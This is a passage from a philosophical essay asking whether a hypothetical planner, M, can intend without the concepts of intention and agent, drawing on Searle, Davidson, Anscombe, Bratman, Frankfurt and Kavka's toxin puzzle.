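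Searle could hardly have said anything else, given his views on children and animals. In *Intentionality* he thought it obvious that babies want milk, and that dogs want to be let out and believe that their master is at the door. Those are desires and beliefs, but he also held that every visual experience represents itself as caused by what is seen. If this required the concept of a visual experience, no dog could see a cat. Pacherie makes a related point about action. We can use very precise concepts to describe how a hand moves, but if an agent needed those concepts to move it, young children and animals could not act at all. An opponent of Searle might conclude that self-reference was never part of the content, in perception or in action, but that conclusion would be just as compatible with M.

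Ordinary thoughts contain something like the self-reference that Searle has in mind. When M thinks at noon "I to fetch water now", the word "now" picks out the time of that very thought, and M can use it without thinking about thoughts. Philosophers call such an element token-reflexive, because its reference depends on the particular occurrence, or token, in which it appears. If an intention refers to itself in this way, it need not describe itself as an intention.

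Pacherie gives a more detailed account of how this could work when someone is already moving. She draws on the neurophysiologist Marc Jeannerod, who studied the representations that guide movement. When a man reaches for a glass, such a representation includes the forces his body must exert and represents the glass as something to handle. It can present a shape as "graspable with thumb and forefinger", while someone just looking at the same object might see a long rectangle. A person can lose one of these ways of representing objects and keep the other. Pacherie mentions a patient with brain damage who could not recognise objects but shaped her hand to fit them when she reached for them.

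On this account, the intention in action represents a process that links the body to a goal. Feedback settles some details, such as the exact force needed to lift the glass, only once the movement has begun. Pacherie uses this to explain Searle's "this intention causes my arm to go up" in two parts. The causal part comes from representing the movement as a kind of process that only a state representing it that way can produce. A magnet pulling on a watch is not that kind of process. The self-referential part comes from perception, which is a stage in the process and ties the intention to a particular glass at a particular moment. The speaker saw the glass before the noise, but seeing it then did not lead him to reach for it or grasp it, so his later drink did not satisfy his first intention.

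This explanation doesn't require the concept of intention. Pacherie thinks Searle was partly right, because self-reference does follow from what the intention in action represents. But she thinks he was wrong if he meant that self-reference was a separate ingredient that could not be explained further.

### M's intention at nine o'clock

Pacherie's explanation fits M's grip on the bucket better than its plan for noon. At nine M is sweeping the floor and has not started to reach for anything. Pacherie says that a prior intention has conceptual content, since it describes a type of action that one could perform in many ways. On Searle's longer formula, it also represents the intention in action that it will cause. She infers that a being capable of prior intentions must have concepts of actions and "some conscious grasp of what an intention in action is". M can think of fetching water, but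 it seems to fail the second requirement.

The inference depends on Searle's analysis of action. Even if every action contains an intention in action, someone can think of the action without thinking of that part, just as M thinks of water without thinking of hydrogen. Searle's shorter formula for the prior intention mentions raising an arm but not what raising an arm consists of.

Pacherie also allows for a grasp of intention that does not require the concept. She suggests that when something blocks or delays a movement, the representation guiding it may become conscious as an image in which the person feels herself carrying out the movement. She says that such an image gives the person a non-conceptual awareness of her own agency, but does not by itself supply the concept of an agent or concepts of action. M might have this awareness if it tried to pick up the bucket and found the handle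 caught on a nail. It is less clear how such an image could be part of a plan for three hours later.

A different view of how plans lead to action avoids the difficulty. In *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, McDowell (2011) considers a woman on the kerb who intends to cross the street when the light turns green. According to Searle, when the light changes, her prior intention starts to produce new intentions aimed at her limb movements. Brian O'Shaughnessy objected that halfway across she still has an intention about the future, to go on to the other side. Searle replied that what remains of the prior intention shrinks as she crosses but continues to produce the intentions that move her legs.

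McDowell thinks there is only one intention throughout, an intention to cross the street. It begins as an intention for the future and becomes an intention in action when its time comes. To have it, the woman must be able to keep track of the time and of how far she has got. M can do both, since it knows when noon has come and whether the bucket is full. If McDowell is right, M's intention at nine does not have to represent a later intention that it will cause, because the intention that takes M to the well is the one it already has.

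That single intention might still refer to itself, and a follower of Harman will say that it must. At nine, M puts the bucket back by the door because it counts on going to the well at noon. The follower of Harman may ask what M is counting on, if not its own intention. M can answer only that it is going to the well. Whether a being can count on its own future action without knowing that it intends to act depends on what an agent must know about what it is doing.

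## The view that an agent must understand itself

When M puts the bucket back by the door at nine, M is counting on itself to go to the well three hours later. Some philosophers think that nobody can count on himself in this way without understanding something about his own mind. Donald Davidson argued that intending requires beliefs, and that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief. Philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe hold that a person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing, and that her action would not be intentional without this knowledge. If either argument succeeds, the description of M may contain a hidden contradiction.

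### The dog under the wrong tree

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson discusses a story that Norman Malcolm told to show that dogs think. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog misses this, and paws at the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson had discussed a version with a squirrel instead of a cat, and granted that it is not hard to credit the dog with such a belief.

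Davidson nevertheless came to think that the dog believes nothing. The oak is the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up that oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, but it is hard to make sense of asking which the dog believes. To think of the oak as a tree, the dog would also need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. Davidson thinks we soon reach beliefs that we have no idea how to test for in a dog.

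We explain what dogs do by mentioning their beliefs and desires, and often have no better explanation. Davidson answers that such an explanation can be justified but wrong. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles, for example, might explain a missile's path by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane.

None of this does much harm to M, who knows that wet grain rots and that goats muddy the well, and whose thoughts about water belong to just the kind of network that Davidson asks for. He also concedes that these points suggest only that there cannot be much thought without language. His main argument is different, and for intention it runs as follows:

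1. Whoever intends something has beliefs.
2. Whoever has beliefs can grasp that he may be mistaken.
3. Grasping this requires the concept of belief.
4. Having the concept of belief requires language.

M clearly satisfies the first step, since it could not plan to fetch water without believing that there is a well and that buckets hold water. Davidson supports the next two with an example. He believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, finds no coin, and is surprised. Without a prior belief, he might have been startled but not surprised. Having the belief and then losing it would not be enough either. To be surprised, he must be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he believes now. Davidson takes this awareness to be a belief about a belief, that the earlier one was false.

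Davidson claims that any single belief requires a large stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have such a stock without being open to surprises of this sort. He does not say that people think about their beliefs whenever they believe something.

For the last step, Davidson argues that the concept of belief requires the idea of objective truth, because a belief can be right or wrong about how things are. People who talk to each other have this idea. Even to disagree, they must have the same thing in mind, and each must know that the other does. Language may not be the only way to get the idea, and Davidson admits that he does not know how to prove that it is, so he offers an analogy. A man fixed to one spot could tell in which direction an object lay, but not how far away it was. If he could move, he could take a second bearing and work out the distance by triangulation. Davidson suggests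 that our sense of an objective world similarly depends on two creatures responding to the same object, with language as the baseline between them.

### Being surprised and thinking about it

Suppose M reaches for the bucket, expecting it to be by the door, and finds it missing. M stops, looks behind the door, and goes out to check the goat pen. If Davidson is right, M has thought something like "my belief that the bucket was by the door was false". But perhaps M has only thought "The bucket isn't here. Where is it?", which is a thought about the bucket rather than about a belief. Davidson seems to confuse being surprised with thinking about one's own mistaken belief.

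Davidson discusses an example of Donald Weiss's that makes the same doubt more vivid. Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet, grows up alone and without language. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and finds that he still can't hammer it flat. He paces, sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Weiss takes this as strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that Arthur must have done so if he is surprised. Yet Arthur could have arrived at the idea of a hotter fire by thinking only about fire and metal.

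Davidson might reply that Arthur and M were only startled, and then changed their beliefs. But a loud bang can startle someone who expected nothing in particular, whereas M stopped because it expected the bucket to be by the door. It seems possible to react because of what one believed without thinking about having believed it. Davidson asserts that surprise requires such a thought, and he may be right about the English word, but he would still have to show that every being with beliefs must be capable of surprise in that sense.

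Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, traces the difficulty to the phrase "concept of belief". In a demanding sense, a person has this concept only if she can think of someone else as representing the world falsely. Most developmental psychologists think children cannot do this until about four. If they are right, having beliefs cannot require the concept in this sense, because two-year-olds already tell us what they want and where they think the ball is. Other psychologists think infants can do it before they talk, in which case the concept does not require language. Either way, one of Davidson's premises is false.

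The phrase also has an undemanding sense, in which a creature has the concept if it understands that things may not be as it takes them to be. Roskies thinks Davidson means this sense, because he ties the concept so closely to surprise. She replies that infants look longer at unexpected outcomes well before they have any language. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes its meaning between them, and then the conclusion does not follow. A follower of Davidson can deny that long looking is surprise in his sense, but would again have to explain why every believer must be capable of surprise in that sense.

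Roskies also doubts the analogy with surveying. Two creatures might become aware of a shared world by acting together on an object, without speaking. I also could not learn from you that a world exists outside my mind unless I already took you to be part of it. *Animal Minds* (1998), a dissertation at Temple University, goes further and argues that a creature without language could show through its behavior that it has beliefs about beliefs.

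Hans-Johann Glock accepts more of what Davidson says. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, he defends a position between denying animals all thought and holding that their thoughts differ from ours only in degree. He holds that animals can have simple thoughts, and that Davidson's points about the network of beliefs help to show how far thought depends on language. But he finds the claim that belief requires the concept of belief "uncompelling". *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) also criticises Davidson's defence of that claim, and of the further claim about language, as overly compressed.

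Glock's allowance for simple thoughts would not cover M's reasoning about the roof and the well, which is far from simple. But the description of M allows it to talk fluently about grain and goats, even though it lacks the concepts of intention and of agent. So one can accept that complicated thoughts require language and deny only that they require thoughts about thinking.

### From the concept of belief to the concept of intention

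Even if Davidson's argument is sound, it shows only that M must have the concept of belief. M might think that its neighbour is wrong about the rain, and realise that it was itself wrong about the bucket, without ever thinking about anyone's intentions. The argument needs a further premise to rule M out.

An intention can fail, much as a belief can be false. Suppose the bucket leaks, and M gets home with almost no water. To see that it has failed, M only has to notice that the bucket is empty while still accepting "I to fetch water". It then looks for something to plug the hole. One might argue that M must also compare what happened with what it intended, which requires the concept of intention. But if M could be surprised by the missing bucket without thinking about its beliefs, it can be disappointed by the leaking one without thinking about its intentions.

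A more promising premise is that nobody can have the concept of belief on its own. Davidson points out that when we explain the dog's behaviour by its belief about the oak, we also have to suppose that it wants to catch the cat. So anyone who explains other people's actions by their beliefs must also have some idea of what those people want. Suppose M sees its neighbour carrying a jar to the old well, which is dry. M can conclude that she believes there is water there only if it assumes that she wants water.

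But wanting water differs from intending to fetch it. M might understand its neighbour quite well in terms of beliefs and desires without any idea of being settled on a course of action. Davidson is in a weak position to object, since his own early theory did without a separate state of intending. If philosophers could overlook that state when explaining action, M might be able to do the same when explaining its neighbour's trip to the well.

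The concept of an agent is harder to leave out. Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, agrees with Davidson that this concept belongs to the "matched set" of concepts we use to describe minds. She thinks nobody can seriously ascribe beliefs, desires or intentions without supposing that an agent has them. If so, and if Davidson is right that M must have the concept of belief, M must have the concept of an agent too, and the description of M is inconsistent. A defender of M would therefore do best to reject Davidson's argument at the coin example, before it leads to the conclusion that M has the concept of belief.

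### The cockerel in the yard

Steward denies, however, that an agent needs beliefs in the full sense. She starts from a remark of Wittgenstein's, that it seems right to say that a cock calls the hens by crowing, but that things look quite different if we imagine the crowing setting them in motion by mere physical causation. Steward thinks it would be too much to suppose that the cock believes that crowing will bring the hens, or that they understand what he wants. But we do think of him as doing something, and she tries to state what this thought involves. On her account, an agent

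- can move at least some parts of what we think of as its body;
- has some form of subjective point of view;
- has at least simple states such as wanting, trying and perceiving;
- settles for itself some matters about how its body moves.

If a cockerel suddenly crosses the yard, we may suppose it saw a dog, wants shade, or is trying to get closer to the hens. Steward observes that we don't naturally describe any of these states as attitudes to a proposition. Instinct may determine that the cockerel needs shade, but we think the cockerel itself settles its exact route. A paramecium is not an agent, though it can look like one under a microscope. A few simple equations govern how this single-celled organism moves, so there is nothing left for it to settle.

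Steward holds that nothing has settled an agent's exact movements before it acts. Anyone who thinks that earlier causes determine everything we do must change this condition or deny that people are agents. The other conditions are less controversial. Many animals meet them, and a creature can do so without thinking of itself as an agent or as anything else.

Steward's reply therefore succeeds against the view that only a being with the concept of an agent can act. But M has to plan as well as act. The cockerel heads for the shade when it is hot, whereas M has already decided at nine what it will do at noon, and its reasoning depends on beliefs, such as that the rain will arrive at about one o'clock. Steward is willing to grant Davidson that animals may have no states that deserve to be called beliefs. The cockerel could still act without beliefs, but M could not make its plan.

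### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Davidson mentions in passing that people normally know without observation what they believe, want and intend. For Anscombe, a similar kind of knowledge is central to action. A man working a pump may have to look to see whether water is coming out, but he knows without looking that he is pumping. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge.

Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, sets out the full version of Anscombe's example, in which a man pumps poisoned water to a house whose occupants belong to the government. Anscombe brings out the order in what the man does by asking "Why?". He is moving his arm to work the pump, and he is working the pump to get water to the house. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is already doing, and Millgram compares the descriptions to nested Russian dolls.

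The man's understanding limits this series. He hopes that a change of government will lead to a utopia, but he has no idea how it would, so bringing about utopia is not something he is doing. Nor do people intentionally do what they are unaware of doing. In Millgram's example, someone chops vegetables on a soapy board and unknowingly gets soap into the salad. "No reason" can be an acceptable answer to "Why?", but someone who says he is going upstairs to get a camera that he knows is in the basement has not given an intelligible answer.

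Anscombe argued against treating an intention as a separate state added to a series of movements. If it were separate, the man at the pump could decide that his intention was only to earn his pay, and so escape the charge of murder. Millgram doubts that this argument is convincing as it stands. Bratman, who treats intentions as states of mind, can answer that an intention has to guide the movements, so nobody can attach one to them as he pleases.

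If Anscombe was right, though, M's defender cannot point to an inner state that makes M's behaviour intentional regardless of what M understands about it. M must know what it is doing and why. It seems to know both. If a neighbour asks why it is picking up the bucket, M can say "To fetch water". If she asks why it is fetching water, it can say that the jar is empty. On Millgram's reading, the links between the answers depend only on "the agent's working sense of what is a way of bringing about what". M has such a sense of buckets and wells, and none of its answers mentions an intention.

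A critic may say that M does not really understand the question. "Why are you shivering?" is about a cause and "Why are you picking up the bucket?" is about a purpose, and perhaps nobody can tell these apart without the concept of doing something on purpose. M would have to respond to them differently, by mentioning the cold in one case and the water in the other. But small children use the past tense for yesterday's lunch and the future tense for tomorrow's before they have the concept of a tense. The critic would need a further argument to show that M could not likewise answer both questions correctly without classifying them.

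Anscombe herself did not restrict intentions to beings who can answer her question. Early in *Intention*, she says that animals can have intentions, though they have no distinct way of expressing them. A cat's movements as it stalks a bird are hardly an expression of intention, she thinks, though the cat may well have one. Later she explains that we ascribe intentions to animals because we describe what they do in the same layered way as we describe what the man at the pump does. We say, for example, that the cat is stalking the bird in crouching and slinking along.

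### Knowing that one intends

Sebastian Rödl and Matthew Boyle base a more ambitious claim on practical knowledge, that intending is a self-conscious state. In *Self-Consciousness* (2007), Rödl argues that acting intentionally and thinking that one is doing so are not separate. When a woman intentionally crosses a street, her thought "I am crossing the street" is part of what makes her movement an intentional crossing, not a report of something that was going on anyway.

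Boyle argues for a similar view of belief in "Transparent Self-Knowledge" (2011). If you ask a woman whether she believes it will rain, she will usually look at the clouds rather than examine her mind. This is puzzling, because clouds are not evidence about what she believes. Boyle's explanation is that, in the basic case, believing something and knowing that one believes it are two aspects of one state. Looking at the clouds lets her make up her mind, and in making it up she already knows what she thinks. If she then reflects on her belief, she makes explicit what she already knew.

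An account like Boyle's could also apply to intention. If someone asked M whether it was going to the well, M would consider whether to go. It would answer by making up its mind, and would thereby know that its mind was made up. This objection is strong because it starts from what M's defenders say about M, which is that it gives up its trip because of the grain and closes the roof to keep the grain dry. One may doubt that a being could hold and revise its plans for reasons while being wholly unaware of holding them. If M is aware of them, perhaps it has the concept of intention and lacks only the word.

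M's defender should grant that M is aware of something, but distinguish knowing that one is doing A from knowing that one intends to do A. When M is on its way to the well, it knows "I am fetching water", which is a thought about itself and what it is doing. It would need a further concept, that of intention, to think "I intend to fetch water", which classifies a state of its mind. In McDowell's example, a woman on the kerb needs to keep track of her progress. He says that "I am crossing the street" may correctly specify her intention even if a bus is going to knock her down halfway. Similarly, someone baking a cake who has beaten the eggs knows that it is time to fold in the flour. Both people know what they are doing and what remains to be done, and they can know this without thinking about their intentions.

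Davidson doubted that people must know even this much. He imagined a man who presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten carbon copies, but does not know whether it is working. If all ten come out, he made ten copies intentionally without knowing at the time that he was doing so. Anscombe's followers can reply that he knew he was writing and why. But they then have to allow that someone can do a thing intentionally without knowing that he is doing it, as long as he knows some narrower description of what he is doing.

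The distinction is less helpful at nine o'clock, when M is sweeping the floor and hasn't started fetching water. Its plan, "I am going to fetch water", has the same form as its prediction, "I am going to be thirsty". Boyle might say that M can't mean them differently unless it knows that it has decided one and merely expects the other. M does treat them differently, since it will drop the prediction if the day turns cool and the plan if there is something better to do. Whether this is enough depends on what tacit knowledge amounts to. If M knows its intention just by being ready to treat its plan this way, it can know it without the concept of intention. If it needs the concept, Boyle has to explain why this readiness is not enough.

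Cats and infants are not counterexamples to Boyle's view, because he thinks that reason changes what it is to perceive, believe and act, rather than adding a layer to an otherwise unchanged animal mind. A cat can therefore have intentions of the kind appropriate to cats, even if ours are self-conscious. M is harder for him to explain because, unlike a cat, it reasons from premises and weighs the future, yet it lacks the self-knowledge that is supposed to come with reason. Boyle could say that this makes M impossible, but he would need a reason beyond the fact that his account has no place for it.

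### Stepping back from a desire

Christine Korsgaard distinguishes human beings from other animals in a similar way. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that an animal's attention is fixed on the world. It perceives, wants and acts, but does not attend to its own perceptions and desires. A human being can notice that she wants something, step back from the desire, and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she says that animals do act, but on principles their instincts supply, while human beings have to choose their principles.

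Lilian O'Brien's *Intentional agency* (2019) illustrates the contrast with two cases. In the first, a hungry cat stalking a pigeon sees a large dog approaching. The cat becomes afraid, retreats, and waits in the sun to see whether the dog will leave. It does not judge that the dog makes the hunt a mistake, or see itself as having two options. In the second, a hungry child reaches for an apple, and her friend frowns and starts to protest. The child hesitates because she thinks the apple is her friend's and that it would be wrong to take it, and after some thought she leaves it.

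O'Brien asks whether an intentional agent must be able to recognise reasons as reasons, and whether it must be able to decide between courses of action that seem open to it. The child can do both and the cat can do neither. O'Brien prefers to count the child and the cat as intentional agents, and to use these abilities to distinguish kinds of intentional agent. M has only the second ability. It saw that it could be on the roof or at the well and decided on the roof, but it never thought of the rotting grain as a reason.

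M can step back from going to the well and ask whether to go or to save the grain, but it can't ask whether its desire to go is a good guide. Korsgaard could object that without this further step M simply acts on its stronger desire, and that its "decision" is just the moment when it starts to do so. This would be a fair description of the cat. It fits M less well, because M went to the well on a morning when it was sleepy and may have wanted to sleep more than anything else. It went because it had already decided to, and explaining this seems to require its plan as well as the strength of its desires.

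Korsgaard could still ask why the plan binds M if M cannot see it as its own decision. M's defender can answer that having the plan keeps M from reopening certain questions, such as whether to lie down. But suppose a neighbour asked M whether it had decided to go to the well or merely expected to end up there. M would not understand the question, and its defender still has to explain how the difference can matter in M's thinking when M has no way to think about it. Philosophers who deny that M can intend have to show why treating a plan differently from a forecast, as M does all morning, requires being able to say what the difference is.

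## How limited agency differs from full agency

Unlike human adults, who can usually tell a decision from an expectation, M cannot say whether it has decided to go to the well or merely expects to end up there. Human adults can also, for example, regret their intentions or defend them to a neighbour. Many philosophers think that agency comes in grades, and that a being can have the lower grades without the higher. On this view, M could be an agent without having all these abilities. But these philosophers disagree about what separates the grades, and so about whether M's grade is high enough for intention.

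### Baker's three grades

In 1981 Lynne Rudder Baker argued that machines cannot intend because they have no first-person perspective. She later divided this perspective into two stages, which she used in "First-Personal Aspects of Agency" (2011) and *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective* (2013) to distinguish minimal, rational and moral agents.

Minimal agents have only the rudimentary stage. Baker, in *Cartesianism and the First-Person Perspective*, describes it as a conscious subject's capacity to perceive things and deal with them from its own position in the world. It requires neither language nor concepts. Babies, dogs, cows and horses have it, and a baby shows it by drawing back from a looming figure. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) quotes Baker's example of a dog that buries a bone and later digs it up. Baker approximates the dog's reasoning as "Want bone; bone is buried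 over there; so, dig over there." The dog is at the centre of its world but does not need to think of itself as being there.

At the robust stage, which comes with language, a person can conceive of herself as herself, without using a name or a description. Baker's test is whether someone can have thoughts like "I wonder how I will die". A person with amnesia could wonder this without knowing who she was. Baker says that a child at the rudimentary stage can do things intentionally but can't conceive of herself as doing them until the robust stage.

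Rational and moral agents both need the robust stage. Baker says in *Human Persons as Social Entities* that people are rational agents because this stage allows them to deliberate, rank their preferences and goals, and try to resolve conflicts among them. It also allows them to reflect on their motives and take responsibility for what they do, as moral agents must.

Baker's minimal agents are simpler than M. The dog reasons about a bone and a place but not about itself, because a minimal agent in her sense has no concept of "I". M, however, thinks "I to fetch water at noon". But M cannot rank its goals as goals, so it is not quite one of her rational agents. It did resolve a conflict between two plans, which she thinks only persons try to do, but it did so by thinking about grain and water. M therefore falls somewhere between her first two grades of agency.

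Baker might deny that M can occupy an intermediate position, because a being that really has a concept of itself has reached the robust stage and can do whatever that stage makes possible. But she also holds that nobody can use a self-concept on its own. Someone who thinks "I promise that I will take care of you" also needs the concepts of promising and taking care, and has to learn them separately. By the same reasoning, M could combine its self-concept with the concepts of water and noon and still lack the concept of intention.

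Reichlin, in *First-Person Morality and the Role of Conscience*, accepts that only beings with a robust perspective can be moral agents, but thinks Baker separates the two stages too neatly. He finds it implausible that a sense of oneself suddenly appears with language, and argues that it develops through a baby's experience of its own body and of the people who care for it. M is not a developing child, since it talks fluently about goats and harvests. But if Reichlin is right, the parts of the robust stage do not all arrive at once, and we should not be surprised to find a being with only some of them.

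### Wantons and persons

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt uses desires about desires to distinguish persons from other agents. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of his view from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, gives the example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it. She wants the desire but does not want it to make her take drugs. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a desire to move her to act. He thinks persons must have such volitions, and he calls a being without them a wanton.

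Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two addicts. Both want the drug, and both also want to stay off it. The unwilling addict wants the second desire to win, and when the craving wins instead, she feels overpowered. The wanton addict has the same conflict but no preference about which desire wins. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt counted all children and non-human animals as wantons. The notes add that his use of "person" seems a bit stipulative, since we would surely still call a human adult without second-order volitions a person.

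Frankfurt allows that a wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, as long as it never asks whether its desires are worth acting on. By this definition M is a wanton, because it cannot think of a desire as a desire, and so cannot want a particular desire to move it to act.

But M is not much like the wanton addict, whose conflict stays unresolved. On the morning when M was sleepy, its plan had already settled what it would do, though M had no opinion about which of its desires should win. Frankfurt's two levels of desire don't include this kind of state, since M's plan is neither a desire about a desire nor just another desire about water.

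### Planning without reflecting

Michael Bratman's distinction between purposive agents and planning agents fills this gap. A purposive agent acts to get what it wants and adjusts to what it finds, like a cat stalking a bird. A planning agent also decides in advance what it will do and fits its other activities around that. In "Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency" (2000), Bratman says that adult humans are purposive agents who also reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as agents who persist through long activities and projects. M makes plans but does not reflect on its motives. It has the last of these features only in part, since it can keep track of a job that takes all morning but cannot think of itself as an agent.

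Bratman's explanation of reflection gives a reason to think that a being could have planning or reflection without having both. Listing the two separately does not show this. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013) sets out the explanation in detail. Bratman uses "policy" to mean an open-ended plan, such as M's habit of mind "when I have finished with the bucket, I to put it back by the door". A self-governing policy is about one's own desires and plans, and determines how much they will count when one deliberates. Millgram compares it to a hiring committee's decision to give a lot of weight to an applicant's field, to use affirmative action only to break ties, and to ignore rank. Similarly, a woman might decide that her wish to impress her colleagues will count for nothing when she chooses what to work on.

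To have that policy, she must think of her wish as a wish. M cannot do this, so it has plans and simple policies but no self-governing ones. However, a self-governing policy is a kind of plan. On Bratman's account, people reflect on their desires with the same capacity for planning that M has, but they apply it to the desires themselves, which M cannot think about.

Suppose a neighbour tells M at eleven that it is too hot to go for water. M thinks about the heat and the empty jar, and says "I'm going". M has endorsed its intention in the first-order sense. A full agent who says "I've thought about my decision again, and it was the right one" has endorsed hers reflectively, which requires thinking about the intention itself. But it does not follow that first-order endorsement requires M to think about its intention.

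The objection that nobody really has an intention until she endorses it reflectively leads to a regress, which Millgram describes in connection with Frankfurt. If a desire is fully mine only because a second-order desire endorses it, we can ask what makes the second-order desire mine, and then ask the same of a third-order desire. The regress is worse for intentions if we accept Bratman's account, because policies then do the endorsing, and policies are intentions. If every intention needs a further intention to endorse it, nobody can intend to fetch water without having infinitely many intentions.

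The opponent might use another of Bratman's ideas to stop the regress. Some policies endorse their own effectiveness, as when a department has a consensus in favour of always deciding by consensus. If M's plan had to endorse itself like this, no further intention would be needed to endorse it. But Bratman requires this only of policies that are meant to represent where a person stands and give her life some unity over time. It would be strange to require it of a plan to fetch water, and the opponent would need a reason to do so besides avoiding the regress.

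### What M can do with a plan

On most days, M keeps to a plan about as well as a full agent does. The full agent has an advantage if she tends to give up too easily, because she can notice that her resolve is weak in hot weather and decide to be stricter with herself. M can only notice that in hot weather it often fails to reach the well.

M can also *drop one of two conflicting plans*, as it did when it chose the roof over the well. But M can drop a plan only because of something it learns about the world, while a full agent can also drop one because of something she learns about the plan itself. Millgram describes someone whose policy is not to start writing until he has sharpened his pencils, made coffee, read all the relevant literature and reorganised his filing system. The policy is a way of putting off writing, though nothing in it mentions this. If he realises that, he can abandon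 the policy for that reason. M, in his place, might notice that it had still written nothing, but it could not see that its policy was a form of procrastination.

M cannot *report an intention*, though this often makes no difference to other people. If the neighbour wants to know whether there will be water tonight, she learns as much from "I'm going to the well at noon" as from "I intend to go to the well at noon". M can even say "Perhaps I'll go" while it is still undecided. The difference shows up more once the intention is over, because M can express an intention only while it has it. A week after the rain, a full agent can explain that she had intended to fetch water that day and changed her mind. M can say that it stayed near the well all morning and then climbed onto the roof, and it may remember saying "I shall fetch water at noon", but it cannot connect these facts by saying that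 it had an intention and gave it up.

This also limits what M can regret. If M had gone to the well and the grain had rotted, M could wish it had closed the hole instead. But people also regret having intended something they never did. Suppose a woman plans to cheat her brother out of his share of a house, but the sale falls through before she does anything, and nobody is harmed. Years later she is still ashamed of what she meant to do. M could have made the same plan and lost the same opportunity, but it couldn't be ashamed of this, because the only thing wrong was the intention, and M has no concept of intention.

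*Binding oneself against a foreseen change of mind* is harder to classify. The usual example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. M can do something like this. If it knows that it usually falls asleep when it sits in the shade on a hot morning, it may choose to sit on a pile of stones instead. It could even give the neighbour its beer and say "Don't let me have this before dark, even if I ask". M would then be predicting and preventing its own later behaviour, much as it would keep goats out of the grain. But M cannot say "Ignore me if I've only changed my mind, but listen if I have a good reason". It would have to list the good reasons in advance, such as a fire or a sick child, and would probably forget some.

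M can *answer for an act* only in a limited way. It can explain why it closed the hole and say it is sorry there is no water, but it cannot use the common excuse "I didn't mean to". If it kicks over the neighbour's jar, it can tell her that it was reaching for the bucket and did not see the jar, and she can work out that the kick was unintentional. The more serious limitation concerns motives. Reichlin thinks that a moral judgement involves stopping to consider one's first reaction and deciding whether to endorse it. When M is angry with the neighbour, it can refrain from hitting her because it would hurt her, but it cannot ask whether its anger is a good thing to act on. Scanlon distinguishes how much control a person needs over his actions for others to be entitled to criticise him from what makes an attitude fully his own. The neighbour may well be entitled to criticise M for some of what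 it does, even though M can neither take ownership of its anger nor disown it.

### A million dollars for an intention

Gregory Kavka's "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983) describes an offer that separates having an intention from carrying it out. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but cause no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. If you have that intention, the money will be in your bank account tomorrow morning, and you may keep it whether or not you drink. You may not have yourself hypnotised or arrange a penalty for failing to drink, such as hiring someone to shoot you.

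Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, so you would probably want to form the intention and collect the money. By tomorrow afternoon, however, you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that, so you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. If you realize this tonight, it is hard to see how you could be settled on drinking. You might repeat "I shall drink it" to yourself until midnight and still not intend to. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on our reasons for doing what we intend, and that a reward for merely having the intention is the wrong kind of reason.

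Someone might instead try to cheat the billionaire's test. Kavka's puzzle assumes that the test is perfect, but Wapner (2024) treats it as a lie detector and puts the accuracy of real ones at 70 to 80 per cent for both truths and lies. Someone who falsely claimed that she intended to drink would then be paid 20 to 30 per cent of the time, so the lie would be worth $200,000 to $300,000 on average. To tell it, she would have to know that she was lying about her intention. M could say "I shall drink it" with no thought of drinking, but it could not try to deceive anyone about its intentions.

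If the billionaire made M the offer, M would understand the toxin, the illness and the money, but not that by midnight it had to intend to drink the toxin. The closest offer it could understand is a million dollars for drinking the toxin. If it took the billionaire to mean this, it might well decide that the money was worth a day's illness. At midnight it would then intend to drink, and it would win the money. A full agent who misunderstood the offer in the same way would win too. She has trouble only if she understands that the billionaire is paying for the intention rather than the drinking.

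M might come closer to understanding the test by watching other people take it. Suppose M learns that a needle on the billionaire's machine moves the night before someone drinks the toxin, and that whoever moves the needle gets the money. It could then work out that it would already have the money by the time it had to drink, and it would be no more settled on drinking than the full agent. But if the needle moved for the neighbour and she poured the toxin away the next day, the full agent would say that she had changed her mind, while M would probably conclude that the machine had made a mistake.

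The puzzle shows that M lacks something, but it also supports M's defender. A person who understands the offer knows exactly what the intention would be and approves of having it, but she still does not have it, so approving of an intention is not enough to produce it. She lacks a reason to drink, and M can think about such a reason, since it concerns a drink, an illness and a sum of money. This does not prove that a being can intend without reflection, but it counts against the idea that reflection is what turns a thought about drinking into an intention to drink.

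David Gauthier argued, against Kavka, that drinking the toxin can be rational, because a person who can adopt the plan and carry it out ends up richer than one who cannot. If he is right, a full agent can choose a plan partly for the benefits of having it, and M cannot. Bratman rejects Gauthier's argument because someone who drank the toxin would regret it afterwards, whereas someone who resists a temptation is usually glad she kept to her plan.

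Almost anyone could win such a prize in some cases. Millgram mentions a driver on the way to San Francisco who could take either of two highways and has no reason to prefer one, so she just has to pick. If the billionaire offered her a million dollars for intending tonight to take the 101 tomorrow, she could form the intention at once, because she would have no reason not to follow through. M can also pick one of two equally good wells, and might happen to pick the one with a prize attached, but the prize could not be its reason for picking that well.

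### Are these powers part of intending?

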